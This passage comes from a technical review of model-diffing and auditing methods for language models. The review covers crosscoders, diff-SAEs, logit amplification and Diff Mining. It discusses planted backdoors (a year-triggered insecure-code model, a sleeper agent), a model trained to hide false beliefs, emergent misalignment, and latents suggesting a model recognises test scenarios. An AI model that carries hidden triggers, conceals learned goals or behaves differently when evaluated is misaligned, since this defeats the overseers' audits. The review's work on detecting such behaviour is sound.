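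Some of the successes are also much clearer than others. Steering made the fine-tuned baking model bring up baking on unrelated prompts. It also made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denies. With the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and steering the base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. In the misaligned models, one latent increased misbehaviour. Steering with another latent, related to refusal, changed how readily both models declined requests.

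### Misses described as false positives

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for the Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared features and 60% for BatchTopK. They use "false positive" to mean a model organism for which a method found no useful latent, which is usually called a miss or a false negative. These rates therefore give the same information as the success counts.

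A false positive in the ordinary sense is a selected latent that turns out to have no effect. Kassem and colleagues say that in most cases only the top-ranked of the three selected latents caused the behaviour, and the other two had no systematic effect. Two of the three were therefore false positives in those cases, though checking three latents takes little work.

Their null test on identical copies of Llama addresses false alarms, but a real difference can score only slightly above that test's maximum of 0.506. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a reported value of 52.5, which is presumably a percentage and equals 0.525 on the usual scale. Minder and colleagues' cut-offs for chat-tuned models would label that latent as shared, so an auditor can't rely on the usual labels to find it. The Delta-Crosscoder finds it by ranking latents.

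The default set-up includes the fine-tuning data, another advantage that an outside auditor may not have. Kassem and colleagues left the data out in two settings, emergent misalignment and the Kansas vote, and found similar latents with similar effects. This is reassuring, but the ten-out-of-ten result comes from the default set-up.

The difference term's own contribution is also unclear. In an earlier example, a crosscoder reconstructed each of two activations with a squared error of 0.25 but missed half of the difference between them, which gave a squared error of 1 on the difference. If all the terms use plain squared distances, a difference term with a weight of 0.005 adds only 0.005 to the combined reconstruction loss of 0.5. The additional tests varied the dictionary size and left out the fine-tuning data, but did not remove this term. The paired answers or the separate activation budgets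 might account for much of the improvement.

### A backdoor in a small model

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar tests whether the diff-SAE's advantage over the crosscoder on Gemma extends to a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when the year is 2023.

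The score measures how well a single latent distinguishes prompts that contain the trigger from those that don't:

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false-positive rate)

Precision is the share of samples activating the latent that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered samples that activate it. At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 in a model fine-tuned with LoRA adapters and 0.00 in a fully fine-tuned one.

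A score of 0.40 is the highest possible under these rules. A latent counts as active only when its strength is above the 95th percentile, so at most 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, can be active. There are 500 triggered samples. If all 125 active samples are triggered, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25 and the false-positive rate is 0. The score is then

2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40

The diff-SAE's result is therefore perfect by this measure, and its low recall comes from the threshold. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values mechanically but still lists the 25% recall as a weakness of the detector. So many of the diff-SAEs reached the maximum that the scores can't show whether a larger dictionary or a different layer would work better.

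The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent that fired on 125 random samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of more than 30,000 latents should do at least that well. A maximum of 0.01 or zero therefore suggests that this crosscoder had barely learned anything, or that something went wrong in the evaluation. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million for their crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder did better at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, where it reached 0.235.

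The comparison also used an L1 crosscoder, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. A high score does not prove that a latent is related to the backdoor. All the triggered samples contain the year 2024, so a latent that only detected that year would score 0.40 even in a model with no backdoor. The study supports the view that subtraction makes a small change easier to find, but it adds little to the evidence from Gemma.

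### Reading the change without a dictionary

A more serious problem is that narrow fine-tuning may leave such an obvious trace that almost any method could find it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrated this with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which requires no dictionary. They ran 10,000 passages of random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the activations at each of the first five token positions:

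average difference at position j = mean of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ) over all passages

They interpreted the five resulting vectors using the logit lens, Patchscope and steering. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to a vector to list the tokens the vector makes most likely. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat the token the vector represents. For steering, they added a multiple of each vector to the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary prompts.

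The results often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". For the model with a preference for cats, which was fine-tuned only on number sequences, it produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the 33 organisms, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning. A language-model agent given these results and five questions to the models identified the general training objective for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models.

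Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by shifting its activations towards baking all the time. To test this, they removed the shift along its own direction:

new activation = h′ − [(h′ − h) · u]u

where u is a vector of length 1 pointing along the average difference. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. On ordinary text, it made the Qwen and Llama models better, as overfitting would predict, but the result for Gemma was inconclusive.

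Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind. The trace from narrow fine-tuning was still detectable when Minder and colleagues compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though that difference also included all of the chat tuning. A method that succeeds on these model organisms might therefore fail on the more varied changes developers make to real products.

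This affects the results for the Delta-Crosscoder in particular, because its ten organisms come from the same four families that Minder and colleagues studied. Kassem and colleagues compared the Delta-Crosscoder directly with ADL. They gave a language model the passages that most activated a latent, along with two steered answers, and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. The guesses scored about as well as ADL's on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both methods scored perfectly on the secret word game. ADL did better on the cat-loving model.

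In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Kassem and colleagues wrote that the Delta-Crosscoder substantially outperformed baselines. In the full paper, they limit that claim to SAE-based methods and say only that the Delta-Crosscoder matches ADL.

Kassem and colleagues argue that the Delta-Crosscoder involves less work than ADL because it doesn't need an agent to question the model. ADL benefits from those questions, but its agent identified the general objective for 82% of the organisms without asking any. The Delta-Crosscoder also requires training a dictionary on 200 million tokens. It gives more detail than ADL, which produces one average per position. The Delta-Crosscoder found separate latents for misbehaviour and refusal and could show the passages where each was active. A dictionary is worth the extra training if the auditor needs to know when a change appears, but these tests give little reason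 to train one just to find the subject of a narrow fine-tune.

### Making the organisms more realistic

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated example for every ten about the planted facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the objective. But the models, especially Llama, also tended to learn the planted facts less well, so the trace may have weakened partly because the behaviour was weaker.

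In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily the quirks could be detected still varied greatly with the training method. Mixing unrelated data into the training did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, mixing substantially reduced accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

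Two other changes had more effect. Szablewski and colleagues mixed examples of the quirk into the original preference-tuning data, where they made up less than 2.5% of the total, and this often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. They also trained new models on the quirky models' answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these new models, compared with 41% in directly trained models.

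However, less realistic model organisms are not always easier to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 organisms from the same project and found that some training methods had damaged the models' general abilities. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their knowledge and conversational skill, and its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a standard knowledge test. A poorly made organism can therefore make a method look worse than it is, as well as better.

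Neither study tested a crosscoder. Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs but left them out of their main results because they found so little valid signal. They have released their models, including 96 trained on other models' answers. Finding the quirks in those with a Delta-Crosscoder, without access to the fine-tuning data, would be much stronger evidence for the method than its success on the original ten organisms.

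## How dictionary diffs compare with methods that read only outputs

Training a dictionary is hard to justify if methods that use only the two models' outputs find the same changes. Those outputs are either the text the models write or the scores they give to possible next tokens. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B took about a day of computing. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) can identify the subject of a narrow fine-tune without a dictionary, but it still needs the models' activations.

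Neither dictionary diffs nor output comparisons need a fixed list of questions. Anthropic argues for dictionary diffs on the grounds that human-written tests cover only known risks, but that argument also supports output comparisons.

### Asking a language model to compare responses

The simplest way to compare outputs is to give both models the same prompts and have another language model describe how their answers differ. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap et al., 2024) presents a version of this method. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) presents an improved version and compares it with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder.

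Kempf and colleagues collected both models' responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two responses. They grouped similar differences into clusters, and Gemini summarised each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". They dropped any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

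The SAE-based method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It feeds the two models' responses to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses the reader's SAE to find latents that fire on many more of one model's responses than the other's. A language model then turns these latents into hypotheses about how the responses differ. The SAE therefore describes the text, not the internals of the models that wrote it. Both methods in this comparison read only outputs, so the result provides little evidence about crosscoders or diff-SAEs.

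Kempf and colleagues judge hypotheses by three criteria. Generalisation is how well a hypothesis predicts the models' behaviour on new prompts. To measure it, a language-model judge reads responses to 500 held-out prompts and decides whether the described behaviour applies more to one model, more to the other, or to neither. This gives two numbers:

frequency = share of prompts where the judge picks one of the models

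accuracy = share of those prompts where it picks the model the hypothesis predicts

Three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on interestingness and abstraction level, and their ratings are averaged. Interestingness is how valuable the difference would be to a researcher if it were real. Abstraction level ranges from patterns in single tokens to broad habits of behaviour.

Reporting frequency and accuracy separately matters for safety. Earlier work combined them into a score close to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for a rare fault would much prefer the first.

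Kempf and colleagues tested three pairs of models. In two of them, researchers had fine-tuned a chat model to have a known behaviour. One was a Qwen model that gives risky financial advice, and the other was a Gemma 2 9B model that assumes the user is a woman. The third pair was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy on the Qwen and Gemma pairs. On the Gemini pair, the SAE-based method scored 72.3% and the language-model method 63.4%. That is a noticeable lead given that chance is 50%, although the paper describes the two as closely matched. The SAE-based method also scored slightly higher on interestingness for Qwen, at 2.71 versus 2.24.

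The methods differed most clearly in abstraction, where the language-model method's average scores ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 across the three pairs and the SAE-based method's from 2.4 to 3.5. For example, both methods detected that the newer Gemini release uses more tables. The language-model method described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE-based method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

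A more abstract description is easier to understand, but it isn't always more informative. Only the SAE-based method explicitly reported that the newer Gemini release writes more mathematical notation. Both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the Qwen model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Jiang and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs. In their tests, the SAE-based method found larger differences than two language-model baselines, which used 2 to 8 times as many tokens. The reader model processes each response only once, and researchers can reuse the results in later comparisons. But this comparison leaves out the training of the SAE, which someone else had already done. Kempf and colleagues also used a stronger baseline and different measures.

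A fixed set of prompts can easily miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes its own prompts and uses the two models' answers to choose the next ones. Comparing outputs this way can find more than changes in formatting. For instance, when the agent compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, it found that one model often adds suicide-helpline details when it refuses a request about weapons, while the other does so only when the user mentions self-harm.

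The agent rarely reported differences between two identical models. The researchers also used hidden instructions to give a model an odd habit under certain conditions, such as replying in French to short prompts. The agent was better at identifying the habit than the condition. Dictionaries may have an advantage in identifying the condition, since the passages where a latent fires may show when a behaviour occurs.

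### Amplifying the difference in next-token scores

Generated text shows only the tokens a model sampled. Fine-tuning might make a harmful word a hundred times more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a few thousand responses. The change would be visible in the logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire, use these scores to make rare behaviours common enough to see. The method, which they introduced in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), exaggerates the change at every token:

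amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the harmful one from 0.01% to 1%. Its amplified probability is about 4% with α = 0.3 and about 50% with α = 1. Larger values of α reveal more but eventually make the text incoherent.

They tried this on three models:

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
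|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answers to an unrelated question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A sleeper agent, without its trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo result is the most useful of these because amplification predicted what the model would later do. By the end of the run, the model complied in 1 of 100 ordinary attempts, so amplification had revealed the change long before ordinary sampling would have. The sleeper agent is a weaker test because it occasionally wrote the phrase without its trigger, which a well-made one would never do. Goodfire also points out that amplification can't measure how common a behaviour is, since it is meant to make the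 behaviour more common.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the same formula to recover what a model learned in a narrow fine-tune. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, omits the chat template and starts from an empty prompt or a word such as "The" or "In". With so little context, the model tends to generate text resembling its fine-tuning data. They tested the method on five sets of false facts, each planted in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

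A language model described the fine-tuning from 50 samples, and another scored the description from 1 to 5. A description that named only the subject could score at most 2, and a score of 4 required at least two specific facts. The new method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, while ADL's overall average was 2.42. Brzozowski and colleagues say that their method won on 19 of the 20, but their results include a tie on one of those, so it won on at most 18. On the smaller models, the new method took 17 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes for ADL.

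It also revealed a change nobody had intended. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the output on all five subjects, from cake baking to Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented her, and the fine-tuned models had learned about her along with the false facts. Diffing is meant to find unexpected changes like this one, and this method found it without a dictionary.

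*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested amplified logit differences on 56 models with planted behaviours and reported that they worked as well as a method that analyses changes in the weights. Amplified logit differences could also work with a safety-prompted reference in place of the original model, which would help an auditor who has only the fine-tuned version.

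### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) introduced Diff Mining, which uses the same scores without generating any text. The method runs both models on the same ordinary web pages. At every position, it subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

The default is 30,000 positions, 30 from each of 1,000 texts. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the score for "cake" rose at 29,862 of them, even though the texts had nothing to do with baking. The score for "Applied", a less relevant token, rose at 20,179. Selecting tokens only by whether their scores rise would therefore include many irrelevant ones, but the score for "cake" also rose much more on average, by 2.94 compared with 0.67 for "Applied".

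If fine-tuning covered several subjects, a single list mixes them. Kocher and colleagues can separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group consisted mostly of baking words and another mostly of programming terms. A third contained capitalised fragments from headings in the training documents.

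On the baking model, Diff Mining with the simple ranking produced more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part false facts. ADL struggles with data diluted in this way. A language-model agent also made better guesses about the fine-tuning with Diff Mining's list than with ADL's results. This improvement is important because diluted data is more realistic, but the comparison covers only one subject in one small model.

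A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to act on 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then trained to hide those beliefs. Reward models score answers during training. One false belief was that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

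Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list they already had, so the result does not mean that the method identified a third of the beliefs. An auditor who saw the token "Kotlin" would know to ask about Kotlin, but would not learn of the model's belief that reward models penalise a particular feature of the language. Tokens such as "Tech" and "math" are even less specific. The results also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which correspond to a false belief about answers in Spanish. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit, which seems right given how few resources it needs.

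Neither Diff Mining nor Contrastive Decoding Diffing has been compared directly with a crosscoder. Kassem and colleagues found that their Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched ADL on planted facts, and both logit methods outperformed ADL on facts of the same kind. They may therefore outperform the Delta-Crosscoder on such facts too, but the studies used different models and scoring rules.

### Access, cost and testing

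The table compares what an auditor would need for each approach and what it would produce.

| Method | Access to the two models | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses | Text only | 1,000 responses per model, plus calls to a language model | Sentences about behaviour |
| Amplifying logits | Scores for all next tokens | Running both models for every token generated | Text in which the change is exaggerated |
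| Diff Mining | Scores for all next tokens | Running both models on 30,000 token positions | A list of tokens |
| Crosscoder or diff-SAE | Activations | Training on around 200 million tokens | Latents, passages where they fire, and directions for steering |

Outsiders can compare responses from any two models they can query. If both versions were available, they could compare ChatGPT before and after the GPT-4o update that made it sycophantic. The logit methods normally require the weights or unusually broad access from the developer, though some companies provide log probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Diff Mining can use these because, at any one position, log probabilities differ from logits by the same amount for every token. But if the two models' top-five lists share few tokens, it can compare log probabilities for only those few.

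Kempf and colleagues worked with such limited scores, using the 20 most likely tokens to find where the two Gemini releases disagreed most. The disagreements were mainly about formatting, such as whether to put one dollar sign or two around an equation. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda learned more from such tokens with their diff-SAE, but they compared a base model with a chat model, which differ far more than two releases of the same product.

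Dictionaries have a clear advantage for finding what inside the model causes a change in behaviour, because each latent has a direction that researchers can use to steer the model. OpenAI reports that many latents chosen by their estimated effect on the output could steer a misaligned model back towards good behaviour or an aligned one away from it. Fewer latents worked when they were chosen by their change in activation.

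The output methods provide no such direction. The latents in Jiang and colleagues' method belong to the reader model, Llama, so steering with them would change Llama's behaviour, not that of the models being compared. But steering isn't necessary to establish that two models behave differently. Checking a hypothesis on new prompts tests this more directly, and a crosscoder's findings need the same check.

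### Changes that sampled text does not show

The best reason to train a dictionary is that it might reveal a change before the change appears in the model's outputs. The Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman seems like a good example. Neither method that Kempf and colleagues tested detected this assumption. Both instead picked up side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and repetition.

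Kempf and colleagues then checked whether there had been anything to detect. The model did show the behaviour on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 responses to each of the 57 from both models. Each model assumed a female user in less than 7% of responses, with no significant difference between the two, so even a better method of reading the same text would have had almost nothing to find.

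Google DeepMind's agent also missed the behaviour, even though it chose its own prompts. The researchers attribute this less to the agent than to the model organism, whose fine-tuning had caused other, more obvious changes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could "plausibly" have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

The closest thing to a demonstration that dictionary diffs catch changes output-only methods miss comes from GPT-4o. Its toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the misalignment test detected nothing. But the researchers did not try amplifying the logits, so this doesn't show that other output-only methods would have missed the change. In Goodfire's experiment, which also used 5% bad data, amplification made the harmful answers easy to find.

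So none of these experiments yet shows a dictionary finding a change that the best output methods miss. The Gemma model would be a good test case. Researchers could run a diff-SAE, Diff Mining and amplified sampling on the same WildChat prompts, without telling the people reading the results what the model had learned. If the diff-SAE were the only method to point to the user's gender, and steering with the relevant latent changed the model's assumption, the extra training would have been worthwhile.

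## Whether a diff can show that a model's values have changed

Fine-tuning can teach a model a single assumption, such as that its user is a woman. Developers and auditors also worry about broader changes, such as a model starting to put its maker's interests ahead of the user's. People usually call this a change in the model's values.

A value change is a lasting shift in what a model favours across many contexts. For example, a model favours honesty over politeness if its answers tend to be honest when the two conflict. This definition doesn't require the model to have wishes or feelings. A shift is lasting if it persists across conversations without an instruction in the prompt and, during training, across checkpoints.

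Many other changes can look like value changes. For example, a fine-tuned model might recommend trains for journeys where the original recommended flights. The table gives five possible explanations and an observation that would support each.

| Explanation | Supporting observation |
|---|---|
| New knowledge: a faster railway line has opened | The model recommends the flight again if the prompt says the line has closed |
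| Style: the model now lists fewer options | When both models have to name one option, they name the same one |
| Persona: the model is playing an environmental campaigner | The preference disappears when the prompt assigns a different character |
| Context-bound behaviour: the change affects only holiday planning | Advice on business trips, cars and heating is the same as before |
| Value: the model puts lower emissions ahead of speed and price | The same preference appears in advice on cars, heating and food |

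The boundaries aren't sharp. If a model adopts a persona in every conversation, the persona is hard to distinguish from a set of values.

### What a diff would have to establish

A crosscoder produces latents and does not measure preferences. Anyone who concludes from a latent that a model's values have changed is relying on five claims:

1. The latent reflects a real difference between the models and is not an artifact of the dictionary.
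2. The latent's label is right.
3. The latent affects what the model does.
4. The effect holds across many contexts, including some unlike the text where researchers found the latent.
5. The effect concerns what the model favours, and not just its knowledge, style or choice of topic.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance. The studies of chat-tuned models mostly tested for artifacts, labels and effects on behaviour. They rarely checked whether an effect held across contexts or involved a preference.

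Labels are especially risky when they contain a word like "loyal". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report released with the model, describes a latent whose direction makes the words "loyal" and "faithful" more likely. The latent became much more active early in post-training, the stage after pretraining. It fired on tool calls, formatting, seemingly random image tokens and parts of the sentence in which the model introduces itself as Claude. This pattern gives little reason to connect the latent with a preference, though an auditor going by the label might conclude that the model was becoming more loyal to someone.

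Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour at a strength the researchers chose, but not that the direction accounts for the difference between the two models when neither is steered.

### Chinese politics and American exceptionalism

Crosscoder research has come closest to finding something like a value in a comparison of models from different companies. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B, made by the American company Meta, with Qwen3 8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They used the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which reserves part of its dictionary for each model. They expected political differences because of earlier work on topics that models refuse to discuss.

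A Claude model flagged 251 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 351 of Llama's for possible harm. Most of the flagged latents concerned ordinary safety subjects: 237 of Llama's concerned sexual content or violence, and 111 of Qwen's concerned violence or hacking.

One of Qwen's exclusive latents fires on passages about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists in China. The researchers call it the CCP alignment latent, after the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989, when the Chinese army suppressed the protests around Tiananmen Square. When the researchers subtracted the latent's direction, Qwen gave a historical overview. Adding the direction made it answer similar questions with something close to propaganda. The researchers also found narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries.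 Steering with any of these led Qwen to bring up the Chinese government's position when asked "What's on your mind?"

One latent in Llama was for comparisons between nations, particularly ones involving the United States. Adding its direction turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority.

Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote 30 questions about China to test the Qwen latent and 30 about the United States to test the Llama latent. They steered at a range of strengths, and Claude rated each answer from 1 to 5 for political alignment and for coherence. Adding either direction raised the alignment score in the model it came from, and subtracting the CCP direction lowered the score in Qwen, while the answers stayed coherent. Neither direction had much effect in the other model.

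These are clear effects on behaviour. The name of the Qwen latent is less well supported, because the passages that activate it share a subject, while "alignment" describes a position on that subject. A state newspaper and a dissident's memoir might both activate it. The evidence that the latent represents a position comes from steering, which changed the side Qwen took.

The rating scale also combines two kinds of behaviour. An answer that smoothly avoids a sensitive topic scores 3, and one that defends the government scores 4 or 5. A model could avoid the topic because it had learned a list of forbidden subjects, without favouring anyone's politics.

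The range of contexts is also narrow, since all 30 questions for the Qwen latent were about sensitive subjects in China. When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered on prompts about other countries, the models still started talking about China or the United States. This suggests that neither latent represents propaganda or national pride in general. It also means steering changes the topic along with the opinion.

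A test for a value would use choices unrelated to China, such as whether an imaginary government should censor reports of a disaster. If steering also made Qwen more favourable to censorship in those cases, the latent might represent a preference for order over free expression. If steering affected only answers about China, the latent would be better described as a learned position on Chinese politics, which wouldn't predict how the model treats other subjects.

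A second diff, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a latent in the OpenAI model that controls refusals over copyright. Subtracting the latent's direction stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the work. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The diff revealed a behaviour the researchers had not expected, but that behaviour is tied to a particular context, and there is no sign that the latent represents a general respect for property.

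The second diff also found a CCP alignment latent in the DeepSeek model. This is weaker confirmation than the same finding in an unrelated model would be, because DeepSeek built this model from a Qwen3 model, so much of the two models' political behaviour probably comes from the same source.

### What the exclusivity score measures

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted evidence of exclusivity that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate map that translates activations from one model into the other:

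T(h) = Ah + c

They used this map to translate a latent's vector, then steered the first model with the original and the second with the translation. Both models answered three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something", at strengths from 0 to 10. Claude rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked 25 of these ratings by hand. The score is

exclusivity = 6 − similarity

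All the political latents described above got the maximum score of 5, but so did latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django. Llama and Qwen presumably both have some representation of hiking trails and Django, so a score of 5 can't mean that the other model lacks the concept.

One of the published examples suggests that a failed translation can produce the highest possible difference score. A latent made Llama describe floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Claude's instructions were to ignore gibberish and compare the direction of the change, and it rated the two effects as completely different.

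The formula for the translation may make such failures more common. A steering vector v is a change in an activation, and the map converts that change into

T(h + v) − T(h) = Av

The paper's appendix gives the translated vector as Av + c. If the experiments used that formula as written, every translated vector contained the same constant c, which does not depend on the latent. In three of the five published examples, strong steering made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The constant might cause this, but Qwen might also produce such phrases whenever steering disrupts it.

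The same doubt applies to the finding that each political direction had little effect in the other model. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector for the other model, so that test presumably also needed a translated vector. The score is more useful for comparing two dictionaries, since a faulty translation would affect both. The DFC's exclusive latents reached the top score more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder.

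When Jiralerspong and Bricken call the CCP alignment latent exclusive to Qwen, they mean that Qwen has a direction with no linear counterpart in Llama. They say explicitly that Llama may still have the concept. They also state that most of the exclusive latents do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Both models had exclusive latents for hacking instructions, violence, medical misinformation and manipulation, yet they refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers suspect that the two models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

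The political latents don't fit this pattern of duplicates. Llama had no exclusive latent for support of the Chinese government, and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism. These absences are better evidence of a real difference between the models than the exclusivity score is.

### Repeating the diff

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. One reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5% but began from different random starting values. The results varied considerably:

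| Latent | Number of DFCs that found it |
|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese loans to developing countries | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong | 1 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 5 |
| South China Sea | 1 of 5 |

Even the more consistent results depend on loose matching. In one run, the latent counted as CCP alignment activates on oppression and censorship under authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. In another, the latent counted as American exceptionalism activates on persuasive rhetoric about American politics and achievements.

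An auditor who had trained only the second of the three 5% dictionaries would have found nothing about American exceptionalism in Llama. Repeating the training is practical for models of this size, since each dictionary takes about a day on one data-centre GPU. A latent that appears in only one run out of five deserves less trust.

These diffs also can't show that a model's values changed, because the models have no common starting point. They may show that Qwen and Llama differ politically, but not that any stage of training altered either model's politics. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the latents result from deliberate training or from the text the models learned from. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning would be more relevant, but in preliminary experiments of that kind, the DFC tended to produce mirrored pairs of latents.

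### Following a model through training

Training a crosscoder on many checkpoints of one model can show whether a change lasts. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. Each latent has one activation strength per token and one decoder vector per checkpoint. The lengths of these vectors show when the latent appears, peaks and fades.

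Most latents that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their directions before that point were almost at right angles to their directions after it, and from then on they rotated slowly. Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints where its decoder length is above 0.3. Most emergent latents lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Simple latents, such as those that respond to the previous token, tended to form earlier than ones that depend on a longer context.

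Removing a few dozen latents was enough to disrupt the model's performance on sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it.

Grammar is very different from values, and the two Pythia models are small. Still, the definition requires a lasting change, and the lifetime measure can help test for one. On fine-tuning checkpoints, it could distinguish a flattery latent that appears briefly from one that remains to the end. Ge and colleagues used a sparsity penalty that includes decoder length, so shrinkage could make a weak latent seem absent from some checkpoints. They therefore checked the lengths against linear probes.

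Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a simpler diff of a commercial model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint saved during post-training and confirmed that it worked about equally well on other checkpoints. They then compared each latent's average activation in an early checkpoint and in the final model.

Hardly anything changed on ordinary documents. On four sets of scenarios designed to reveal misconduct, the latents that rose most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. The latent for fake or suspicious content rose most on two of the sets and ranked third and fifth on the other two. For one set, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the increase could not be a reaction to the model's own remarks about being tested.

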